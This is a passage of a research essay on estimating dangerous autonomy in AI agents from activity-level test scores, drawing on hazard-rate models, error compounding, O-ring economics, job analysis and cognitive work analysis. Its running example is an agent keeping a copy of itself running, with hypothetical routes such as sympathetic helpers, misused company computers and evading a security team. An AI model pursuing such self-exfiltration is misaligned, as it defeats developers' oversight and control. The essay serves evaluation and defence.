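Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, with failure at any one ending the attempt, as in the ten-step example without retries.

The model fitted METR's early data fairly well, but it made agents look too reliable on shorter tasks. It predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long. The model fitted human results even less well. People's success rate was about 50% at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would reduce it to 0.4% at 12 hours, but Ord noted that it was still above 20%. He suggested that people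 might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data might combine people of very different ability.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is smaller. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 0.1% of the time if the hazard is constant, but about 6% of the time if k is 0.6. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard would therefore greatly understate the danger from an agent that could make many attempts at a very long job.

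The same curve makes agents look less reliable on short tasks. It predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and both curves fit the data about equally well. Ord concluded that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

However, the hazard may not fall during any individual task. Zhao showed that the same pattern appears if each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 28% on four-hour tasks and 13% on eight-hour tasks. The first four hours seem to eliminate 72% of attempts and the next four only 55% of the remainder. The hazard appears to fall because the harder tasks account for a shrinking share of the successes, even though it stays constant within each task.

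Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. But that analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

To test assumptions of this kind, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each answer was needed for the next step. The model completed the first 24 steps correctly in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 72% when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 32 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the instructions explained most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

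When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task. Evaluators do much the same when they start an agent from a prepared milestone, so their scores may overstate what it could do in one continuous run. Both models are small, and arithmetic is much simpler than agents' usual work, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in leading agents.

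### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied long tasks from the opposite direction, starting with the accuracy of a single step. If a model completes each step with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p at 90%, the chance of a perfect run falls below half at the seventh step. At 99% it takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a system complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success, though it barely changes the score on a test of single steps. An evaluator who sees activity scores level off near 100% could easily miss a large increase in danger.

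To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have left that chance at 86%.

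Some of this decline came from the growing amount of text the model had to process, and the rest came from its own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more errors later, and so did larger models. Models trained to reason before answering did not. One of them, GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which would imply about one error in 10,000 steps if errors were independent. Zhao's models also reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer chains, so reasoning probably removes one cause of the decline but not all of them.

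Sinha and colleagues treated any mistake as failing the task, so their horizons may be too short for jobs in which an agent can undo its errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) looked more closely at whether a model recovers. Qwen3-8B, this time without reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. It had to count the records, copy and add up details from each one, and notice any it had seen before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its errors in recognising duplicates became about six times as common after step 200. A single error rate for keeping the ledger would have hidden this difference.

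Serval then secretly added 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. If an evaluator's software supplies such reminders but the agent wouldn't get them in the real job, the test will overstate how well the agent recovers from errors.

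Agents on more realistic tasks also make mistakes that follow from earlier ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that invalid actions were the most common errors but mostly resulted from earlier mistakes in reasoning or planning. An evaluator who counted each invalid action as a separate weakness might think that an agent had dozens of problems when fixing one would remove most of them, and so underestimate how close the agent was to dangerous autonomy.

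The kinds of failure also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models, in settings that included websites and databases. Planning and memory failures became dominant in the longer tasks. An AI model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 40 runs. If short tests seldom trigger the failures that derail long tasks, multiplying the scores from those tests will overstate the danger.

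Longer tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, suggests that they may require more judgment, more specialised knowledge or better time management. METR tried to avoid long tasks that were just several short ones in a row. An agent could therefore fail a long task because it lacks an ability that none of the short tasks required, and its error rate on the short tasks would not predict this.

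### When one weak activity decides the outcome

Economists have a similar way of combining tasks, called the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. It takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, the value of a product depends on the quality q of every task that goes into it:

value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

One task done very badly can ruin the whole result, however well the others are done. An average score hides this. An agent that scores 90% on nine necessary activities and zero on the tenth averages 81%, but it cannot do the job unless there is another way to do it.

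Under this model, danger can also rise suddenly. If nine activities are at 90%, raising the tenth from 50% to 90% increases the chance of finishing the job from 19% to 35%. If the other nine are at 50%, the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Evaluators may see little change for a long time and then a large increase when an agent overcomes its last serious weakness.

Gans and Goldfarb applied this model to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. They assumed that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide between tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb criticised common measures of how exposed jobs are to automation because these measures add up scores for individual tasks and so miss this effect.

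AI agents can shift their effort in a similar way. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, which gives it about a 4% chance of finishing. If the nine steps come to take so little effort that it can make ten independent attempts at the hard one, its chance of passing that step rises to 65% and its chance of finishing to 25%, even though its score for a single attempt at each activity has not changed. A person could also do the hard step for the agent, which would make the job less autonomous but not necessarily less harmful.

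Kremer assumed that a firm could not replace one excellent worker with several mediocre ones. For AI agents, the equivalent assumption fails when the agent can easily retry and can tell which attempt succeeded. For example, an agent can try a thousand passwords, but it may get only one chance to deceive a security officer. Multiplying the scores for single attempts will understate the danger from guessing passwords, but is more reasonable for deceiving the officer.

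### What to measure before combining the scores

Evaluators need evidence about how the activities affect one another. When they start an activity from the agent's own earlier work, they should record the results separately according to whether that work was good, poor but still passed, or failed. If success at the second activity depends heavily on how the first went, they should use those separate success rates instead of an overall average.

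Evaluators also need to know how often a retry succeeds after a failure. This becomes harder to measure as agents improve. An agent that fails 10% of the time will produce only about ten first failures in 100 runs, and if six of the ten retries also fail, the true failure rate for retries could plausibly be 30% or 80%. Evaluators can get more data by saving the agent's situation immediately after a failure and restarting it from there many times. They should also record what the failure destroyed, such as money, access or secrecy, because these losses determine whether the agent can continue from the same point.

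To measure recovery, evaluators can introduce a mistake, as Serval did, and see whether the agent notices and repairs it without a reminder. They should include mistakes that don't trigger an immediate error message, because an agent may respond well to a program that crashes but overlook a wrong number in its accounts.

Evaluators who already repeat their tests can check the effect of length with fairly little extra work. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and including short and long tasks that begin the same way. If agents do worse on the shared beginning of the longer tasks, scores from the short ones will overstate their chance of finishing a long job. Evaluators can also vary the conditions, for example by giving the agent less time or a longer history, to see whether performance on several activities drops together.

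If an agent scores zero on an activity, evaluators can give it the goal without prescribing the activity, ask specialists for other ways to reach the goal, and test how often each one works.

Without such evidence, evaluators can still report a range. For the ten-step job with one retry per step, assuming the steps are independent of each other, the chance of success ranges from 35% if retries never help to 90% if each retry is independent of the first attempt. If a danger threshold lies within that range, evaluators cannot tell from the activity scores which side of it the system is on.

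## What personnel psychologists learned about lists of tasks

Any way of combining activity scores depends on a list of activities that people have to write. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers hire, train and assess workers, have been checking for decades how well people do this. Job analysis is their term for systematically describing what a job consists of and requires. By the late 1980s, large organisations were each spending between $150,000 and $4 million a year on it, partly to meet US legal requirements for fair hiring.

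An AI evaluator can make an agent look safer than it is by including an unnecessary activity on the list, or more dangerous than it is by leaving out a necessary one.

### How well people describe work

Workers, their supervisors or outside analysts usually write the description as a list of statements about the job, then rate how often each task comes up and how important it is. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, listed 16 ways these judgments could go wrong. Some are social. Members of a committee may go along with a senior colleague, or workers may exaggerate the demands of a job when their pay depends on the result. Others are cognitive. People may recall a rare, dangerous task more easily than a dull one and so overestimate how often it happens. Morgeson and Campion took most of their evidence from other areas of psychology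 and did not claim to know how large each error was.

Green and Stutzman (1986) gave 290 workers a list of 120 tasks, five of which had nothing to do with their jobs. Of the workers, 57% said they spent time on tasks they could not have performed, and 72% rated such tasks as somewhat important. Green and Stutzman could not tell whether the workers had been careless, misread the statements or wanted their jobs to look complex.

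People who have never done a job describe it even less reliably. Friedman and Harvey (1986) compared experts with novices who had only a job title or a written description. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.90 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best group of novices reached 0.45, and giving novices more information about the job did not make them more accurate. AI researchers who list the steps of running a criminal business are in much the same position as those novices.

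Only some of this applies to tests of AI agents. A computer can record whether an agent rented a server, so that score doesn't depend on anyone's memory or vanity. But people still decide which activities to test, which are essential and how long each would take a human, and those are the kinds of judgment that go wrong in job analysis.

Morgeson and Campion thought errors were unlikely when people rated concrete, observable tasks, such as changing the fan blades of a jet engine once a week. They expected more errors in ratings of importance and of the abilities a worker needs. In an experiment by Morgeson (2004), people did inflate statements about abilities more than statements about tasks. So an evaluator can trust a systems administrator who recalls opening a new account last month more than one who says the job takes exceptional judgment. DeepMind's claim that severe harm would require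 stealth at the level of the best humans is about ability, so it needs stronger support than a list of observable steps would. If severe harm requires less stealth than that, the danger is greater than the claim implies.

### Agreement between raters

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. It separated specific tasks, such as "cleans teeth using a water-pick", from general activities that occur in many jobs, such as estimating quantities. Reliability between raters, meaning how closely their ratings rose and fell together, averaged 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for general activities.

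These averages come from studies with different numbers of raters, which matters because averaging more ratings cancels out more of the raters' individual quirks. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

One rater with a reliability of 0.30 is not much use, but the average of five such raters has a reliability of 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula behind these figures to compare studies as if they all had the same number of raters and items. With 25 raters and 300 items, ratings of specific tasks were still more reliable than ratings of general activities, at 0.73 against 0.65. With five raters and 100 items, they were slightly less reliable, at 0.31 against 0.38. An evaluator who consults five experts should therefore not assume that their ratings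 are reliable just because the activities are specific.

The choice of raters also mattered. For specific tasks, with five raters and 100 items, trained analysts reached 0.76 and workers describing their own jobs reached 0.39, though the analysts' figure comes from only ten estimates.

A list of tasks can be highly reliable and still wrong. Five security experts may agree on a list after discussion because the most senior of them wrote it, and all five may have forgotten the same step. Morgeson and Campion warned that pressure to conform can raise agreement while making the data worse. Dierdorff and Wilson also wanted to pool studies of accuracy but found too few. They suggested that researchers either had not done such studies or had left them unpublished because they disliked the results.

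### Rating the whole job or its parts

Detailed task lists take a lot of work, so some psychologists asked whether a holistic rating would do just as well. A holistic rating is a single overall judgment of a job or performance, made without first scoring its parts.

Sackett, Cornelius and Carron (1981) grouped foremen's jobs at a chemical plant in two ways, once using detailed task ratings and once using overall judgments of similarity from people who knew the jobs. The two methods produced much the same groups, and the overall judgments took far less work.

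Butler and Harvey (1988) got a much less encouraging result with the Position Analysis Questionnaire, a standard form for describing almost any job. Analysts normally rate many specific items, and a formula combines these ratings into scores on broader dimensions of work. Butler and Harvey asked professional analysts, trained graduate students and untrained undergraduates to rate the broad dimensions directly. In all three groups, the direct ratings agreed poorly with the scores built from the items. They concluded that the raters had too much information to take in at once.

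The two studies asked for different kinds of judgment, so they are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Someone can see that two foremen do similar work without being able to say how much decision-making either job involves. Similarly, a security expert might correctly judge that keeping a hidden copy of an AI system running is much like running a criminal server network. That would help an evaluator decide whom to consult, but it wouldn't make the expert's rating of how much planning the job requires any more reliable.

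Later comparisons mostly favoured ratings built from parts. *Call Me Old Fashioned* (2001) compared overall ratings and ratings built from parts with a separate analysis of the job. The ratings built from parts came closer to that analysis, although agreement between raters was inadequate with every instrument. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* (Gibson, Harvey and Harris, 2007) found that overall ratings of O*NET's general activities poorly matched ratings built from specific items.

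On the other side, *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003) had 303 students make both kinds of rating, sometimes while remembering an eight-digit number. Their overall ratings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.74 between the distracted and undistracted conditions, compared with 0.66 for the detailed ratings. But distracted students agreed with one another less about the overall ratings than about the detailed ones. A person's overall judgment may therefore be steady and still differ from other people's.

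Experience can also widen the gap between the two kinds of rating. Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues (2016), in *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness*, asked professional managers to rate their own jobs both ways. The two ratings matched less well among managers who had more experience of the work or answered carelessly. The effects were modest, with task-related experience explaining another 4.7% of the variation in ratings on average and carelessness another 6.2%. Morgeson and colleagues suggested that experienced people remember a familiar sequence as a single unit and no longer think about each step.

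This is a problem for evaluators, who want to consult the most experienced people they can find. Someone who has run servers for twenty years may not mention saving the login details, because they do it without thinking. If the evaluator leaves that step out, the tests will overstate the danger from an agent that keeps losing its logins. A person who learned the job last year may be more likely to mention the step.

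### What workers do beyond their listed tasks

Even a careful list of someone's tasks can leave out much of what makes them good at the job. Borman and Motowidlo (1993) distinguished task performance, the technical work itself, from contextual performance, which supports the organisation and the people around that work. They described five kinds of contextual performance: persisting with extra effort, volunteering for work outside one's formal duties, helping others, following rules even when inconvenient, and supporting the organisation's aims.

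Motowidlo and Van Scotter (1994) tested the distinction on 421 US Air Force mechanics. Supervisors rated each mechanic's task performance, contextual performance and overall performance. Task and contextual performance each contributed independently to the overall rating, so the rating of a mechanic's technical work alone was not enough to predict it.

But Borman and Motowidlo were describing what makes workers valuable to an employer, which is a broader question than whether they can finish a job. An unhelpful mechanic can still repair an aircraft. An agent doing something illegal has little need to follow inconvenient rules, and a lone agent has no colleagues to help. The idea matters more if several agents work together to keep copies running. One might notice that another has forgotten to pay a bill, even if nobody assigned it to check. If the group depends on such help and the evaluator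 tests only each agent's assigned work, the scores will overstate the danger from the group.

Adding these activities to the list brings back the problem of unreliable ratings. In *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings*, Bhavsar studied 141 employees of a non-profit organisation. Their ratings of core tasks were unrelated to their attitudes, conscientiousness or performance. Their ratings of "citizenship" activities (close to contextual performance) were somewhat related, so a fuller list may depend more on who helps to write it.

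Workers also have to cope with change. Pulakos and colleagues (2000) studied this using critical incidents, which are accounts of particular occasions when someone did a job especially well or badly. They analysed more than 1,000 incidents from 21 jobs and found eight kinds of adaptive performance:

- handling emergencies
- handling stress
- solving problems creatively
- dealing with unpredictable situations
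- learning new tasks and technologies
- adapting to other people
- adapting to other cultures
- adapting to physical conditions

Pulakos and colleagues then turned these into a questionnaire and gave it to more than 3,000 people in 24 jobs. The answers fell into the same eight groups. This is good evidence that adaptability takes several forms at work, but it doesn't show that an AI agent's adaptability would divide the same way. Software doesn't have to adapt to heat or heavy lifting, and an agent that adapts easily to a new program might adapt badly to a suspicious person.

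Unpredictable situations and new procedures matter in the running example. If the company that rents out the machine starts requiring a video call with every customer, an agent that passed "rent a machine" under the old rules may get stuck, and its score would then overstate the danger. A more adaptable agent might find a provider that doesn't require the call.

Griffin, Neal and Parker (2007) combined several of these ideas by distinguishing proficiency (meeting the known requirements of a role), adaptivity (responding to change) and proactivity (starting change oneself). A worker can show each of these in individual work, as a member of a team or as a member of the organisation, which makes nine combinations. The table applies them to a group of agents that keeps copies of itself running.

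| | Individual work | Team | Whole organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | Pays its bills on time | Passes on login details that others can use | Gives outsiders the same cover story as the other agents |
| Adaptivity | Changes its payment method when the provider does | Takes over when another agent loses its machine | Adjusts when the group moves to another country |
| Proactivity | Finds a cheaper machine before money runs short | Suggests a better way to share backups | Proposes a new source of income |

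Griffin and colleagues found support for these distinctions in supervisors' ratings from 32 organisations and employees' self-ratings at two others. They also explain when each kind of performance matters, which is just as useful to evaluators. If an employer can specify the work in advance, proficiency may be enough. Adaptivity and proactivity matter when conditions are uncertain, and the team and organisation columns matter when people depend on one another.

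A test that gives one agent a fixed assignment covers the top left cell of the table and perhaps part of the cell below it. That may be adequate for a quiet job that one agent does alone, but the test leaves out much more of a job in which agents work together while a security team tries to find them. Sanchez and Levine (2001) similarly urged employers to look beyond individual responsibilities when defining what work requires, while keeping their measurement sound, in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twentyfirst centuries*.

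### Why it still makes sense to score the parts

Research on hiring suggests that it would not be better to watch an agent for a while and ask an expert for an overall verdict instead. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled studies that compared two ways of using information about applicants, such as test scores and interview ratings. In one, a fixed rule combined the information, for example by adding up weighted scores. In the other, experts considered the information and formed an overall impression.

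The fixed rules predicted later job performance clearly better than the experts' impressions did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that the rules accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

Experts can also be wrong about which information is worth having. Dakin and Armstrong (1989), in *Predicting job performance*, surveyed personnel consultants in New Zealand about the tools they used to choose employees. The consultants said they used the tools they believed best predicted job performance, but their beliefs were unrelated to how well the tools had predicted it in published research.

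This is a strong argument for scoring activities separately and deciding in advance how to combine the scores. An evaluator who judges from an overall impression of the results may give too much weight to one spectacular success or one silly mistake. A fixed rule applies equally to every agent, and other people can check it.

But Kuncel and colleagues compared ways of combining information that someone had already chosen to collect. Suppose success at a job depends on writing, arithmetic and noticing one's own mistakes, but an employer tests only the first two. A good rule may predict performance better than an expert does by making better use of those two scores, but the list of skills is still incomplete. Even the rules left about 81% of the variation in performance unexplained, although some of that probably came from luck and from errors in measuring performance.

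Employers can also see how the people they hired turned out and adjust their hiring rule accordingly. AI evaluators can't adjust their rule this way because nobody has a record of hundreds of AI agents that did or didn't carry out a catastrophe. The usual hiring rule, which adds up scores, would also hide a zero on a necessary activity, just as an average does.

The results on hiring and job analysis therefore fit together. Experts are most useful for saying what a job involves and what the tests have missed, but a fixed rule usually combines the scores better than they do.

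### Checks that evaluators can borrow

Critical incidents are a good way to find missing activities, because they start from what happened instead of the existing list. An evaluator studying the running example could ask systems administrators, fraud investigators and people who respond to cyberattacks to describe a particular occasion when the work went unusually well or badly, including the circumstances, what someone did and the result. Records of agents' long runs can supply more incidents, including mistakes that people rarely make.

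The evaluator then tries to match each incident to an activity on the list. An incident that matches none of them points to a gap in the list. Flanagan, who set out the method in 1954, suggested that a collection was large enough when another 100 incidents added only two or three new kinds of behaviour. But investigators mainly know about criminals who got caught, so their stories may make the job look harder than it is. If the evaluator treats every difficulty in those stories as unavoidable, the list will understate the danger.

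Several experts, including veterans and people who learned the work recently, should also say what the list omits. Morgeson and Campion advise collecting opinions individually before any meeting, so the evaluator can see whether anyone later changed their mind to fit in with the group.

Independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how much everyone has missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch and see how many of them turn up in the next. If one expert names A activities, another names B, and C appear on both lists, the estimated total is

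N = A × B / C

Suppose one expert names 20 activities and another names 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and the experts have named 25 between them, so about five are probably missing. This estimate assumes that the experts' lists are independent and that every activity is equally easy to think of. In practice, both experts will tend to remember the obvious activities and forget the dull ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

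Green and Stutzman's bogus tasks can help with the opposite problem, a list that demands too much. An evaluator can ask experts which activities are indispensable, and include a few that sound plausible but that the job clearly doesn't need. An expert who calls the bogus ones indispensable may be answering carelessly or exaggerating, so the evaluator should give that expert's other answers less weight. The evaluator can also ask the experts how they would do the job without each real activity they call indispensable.

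Finally, before seeing an agent's activity scores, experts can judge whether it could do the whole job. If the fixed rule gives a much higher estimate than the experts do, the evaluator should ask the experts what they think the agent would get wrong, and test that. If the rule gives a much lower estimate, the evaluator should ask the experts how else the agent could do the job, and let it try. Averaging the two estimates would hide the disagreement without finding its cause.

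## What cognitive engineers learned about work that cannot be listed in advance

Asking more experts can fill the gaps in a list of tasks, but only if a complete list is possible. Cognitive engineers study how people think and work with machines in places such as power stations, cockpits and operating theatres. They found that workers in many of these jobs decide each step as they go, so nobody can write down the whole sequence beforehand.

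Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied such work, explained the problem in a 1999 book by comparing directions with a map. Directions such as "turn left at the church, then take the second right" are easy to follow, but they are no help if the road past the church is closed. A driver with a map can find another way, though using the map takes more effort because the driver has to work out the route.

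A task list is like a set of directions, which can fail when a road closes. An agent may complete every listed step under the expected conditions but fail when those conditions change, in which case a test based on the list would overstate how dangerous the agent is.

### Analysing constraints instead of steps

Vicente built on research by Jens Rasmussen's group at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group began in the early 1960s by trying to make nuclear equipment reliable. The engineers could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still happened. They reviewed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. These errors happened in unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen, so the workers had no procedure to follow. In nearly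 all the cases, the workers could have coped if they had known what state the system was in.

A review of accidents can't show how often workers improvise successfully when they meet something unfamiliar, because it leaves out the times they did. But it gave Rasmussen a reason to study what workers need to know about their surroundings, as well as the steps they normally take.

The method that grew out of this research, cognitive work analysis, describes the constraints on a job. A constraint is a limit that any successful way of working has to respect. The analysis has five phases, illustrated here with the running example of an agent that keeps a copy of itself running:

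1. Work domain analysis covers what the work is for, which priorities it has to satisfy and what resources are available.
2. Control task analysis covers what has to get done in particular situations, such as when the copy stops responding.
3. Strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing it. The agent might restart the copy, reload an earlier version or move to another machine.
4. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers who does which part and how they communicate.
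5. Worker competencies analysis covers what a worker has to notice, know and work out in order to do all this.

The first phase, work domain analysis, differs most from a task list. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, explain the difference using a house. Someone who watches a family and lists their tasks will record people entering through the front door, but may miss the day someone forgets the keys and climbs in through a window. Work domain analysis records where the doors and windows are, which covers both routes and others that nobody has used yet.

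The analyst describes the house at five levels: its purposes, people's values and priorities, the general functions it has to provide, what its objects can do, and the objects themselves. Each level provides the means for the one above. A stove produces heat, heat makes cooking possible, and cooking helps keep the family well. The analyst records "cooking" rather than "boiling pasta" or "frying fish", so a short description covers many cases. Some constraints are physical, like the number of beds for guests, and others come from people's intentions, like a family's decision to spend less than it earns.

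### Self-copying as a set of constraints

In the running example, the task list's goal was a working copy on a machine the agent paid for. Specifying payment commits the agent to one way of getting the machine. An analyst doing a work domain analysis would ask what the payment is for.

| Level | What the analyst records | What the task list missed |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The system can go on operating | The agent doesn't have to pay for a machine or control it alone |
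| Values and priorities | Cost, speed, secrecy, surviving a loss | A slow or occasional copy might be good enough |
| Functions | Computing, storage, moving files, upkeep | Somebody else could provide any of these |
| What objects can do | Capacity of machines and connections; powers of providers and security staff | Some limits apply to every route |
| Objects | Model files, machines, accounts, money, people | Willing helpers are a resource too |

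A person who sympathises with the agent could run the copy on their own machine, or the agent could misuse computers that a company already lets it use for legitimate work. If the agent has no machine for a while, somebody who kept the files could start the copy again later. An agent that fails "get money" or "rent a machine" might still manage one of these routes, so a rule-out argument based on the failed activity would understate the danger.

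In the notation used earlier, where J stands for "the system can do the job", the rule-out argument relied on J → Aᵢ for a single activity. With several routes, R₁ to Rₘ, the premise becomes

J → (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₘ)

and the evaluator has to show that the system fails every one of them. Suppose there are three routes, the agent has a 10% chance of succeeding by each, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An agent could only use that advantage if it noticed that one route had closed and switched to another, which tests of the separate routes would not measure.

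The same analysis can also strengthen a rule-out argument, because some constraints apply to every route that begins inside the developer's network. For example, if the model files take up one terabyte and the only outbound connection carries 100 megabits per second, moving them takes about 22 hours. A developer that can reliably detect and stop a transfer within that time has an argument that doesn't depend on how the agent would pay for a machine. The argument holds only if there is no other connection and no copy of the files is already outside the network.

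An analyst can still leave routes off the map, and may include some that the agent can't use. Evaluators therefore need to test the extra routes, because counting them all as available would overstate the danger.

### What people do when the plan runs out

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, used the term "situated action" in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* for action that depends on the circumstances in which people find themselves. One of her examples is a person about to canoe through rapids. The canoeist may plan to keep left and then cut between two rocks, but once in the water responds to the current from moment to moment. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good starting position but doesn't determine each stroke of the paddle.

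Suchman also watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The designers had given it a plan for each copying job, but it could track users' progress only through the few events it could detect, such as a button press. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, the machine went on to the next step and left them confused. Automatic grading of AI agents can fail in a similar way, because a grader that looks for a list of expected events may give credit to an agent that produced one by accident.

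Vera and Simon replied to Suchman in 1993 that systems which work from explicit symbols, such as planning programs, can also respond to changing circumstances. Today's agents often write a plan and revise it as they go, which supports that reply. But an agent's first plan still isn't a good measure of its ability. An agent may write an excellent plan and stick to it after it has stopped making sense, or write a vague one and improvise well.

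Most workplaces combine planning with improvisation. Suchman's *Centres of coordination* describes control rooms, including those for airport ground operations, where staff send people and equipment to distant places. The staff work to a timetable but also have to respond quickly to urgent problems. A task list based on the timetable would describe a quiet day quite well, but it would leave out those urgent responses.

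Safety specialists distinguish between work as imagined, which appears in procedures and managers' descriptions, and work as done. French-speaking ergonomists such as Jean-Marie Faverge were studying the difference by the 1950s, and *Work Analysis* notes that ergonomists in France, Belgium and Denmark have traditionally avoided the term "task analysis". When railway workers protest by following every rule exactly, service can slow down badly, because it normally depends on small adjustments that the rules leave out. Psych Safety's *WAI vs WAD* argues that such differences are useful information. It blames the habit of treating them as a problem on the old industrial assumption that managers should plan the work and workers should carry it out.

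An evaluator's list of activities describes work as imagined. Evaluators have an advantage over ergonomists in studying work as done, because software can record everything an agent does. Comparing those records with the list will show which activities successful agents skipped, which they added and when they returned to earlier ones. If successful agents often skip an activity the evaluator considered necessary, failing at that activity is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

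### Judgments that experts cannot easily explain

Records of what people did don't show why they did it. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, expect and decide as they work. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one of the best known, the critical decision method, which builds on the critical incidents that personnel psychologists collect. The interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult incident, reconstructs the timeline, and goes back over each decision. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, what a beginner would have missed, and what would have changed the expert's mind.

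In Klein's most famous case, a fire lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense, but Klein questioned him and found a better explanation. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, the fire was oddly quiet, and water had little effect, because the main fire was in the basement. A task list entry such as "decide when to withdraw" would not explain what that decision involves.

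Interviews work only if experts can eventually recall what they noticed. Annett describes skilled machine operators who did not know which cues they were using for an important decision. Researchers blocked one source of information at a time and found that the operators were relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product.

Evaluators can use the same technique on an agent. If the agent reliably notices that its copy has stopped, the evaluator could remove the error message, then the log entry, then the regular status report, and see when the agent stops noticing. If the agent relies on a message that only the test software provides, the original score was too high.

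*Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2018) criticises cognitive task analysis for concentrating on mental activities such as remembering and planning, and repeats Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's winding path looks complicated mainly because the ground is uneven. Similarly, an AI agent's impressive run could owe a lot to well-organised files and clear instructions, and a failed run may reflect a broken tool in the test. Evaluators can separate the agent's contribution from the environment's by running the same agent in different environments.

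### What changes when a machine takes over an activity

Evaluators also use task lists to estimate how much of a job people could hand to an AI system. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared what people and machines each do better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces how such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists suggest dividing a job into tasks and giving each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine.

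*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) showed that when designers automate what they can, they leave the operator with whatever remains, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Their skills also fade without practice, though an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

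Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that those who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time. The machine's automatic corrections may also have hidden the problem until they could no longer compensate for it. The best automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

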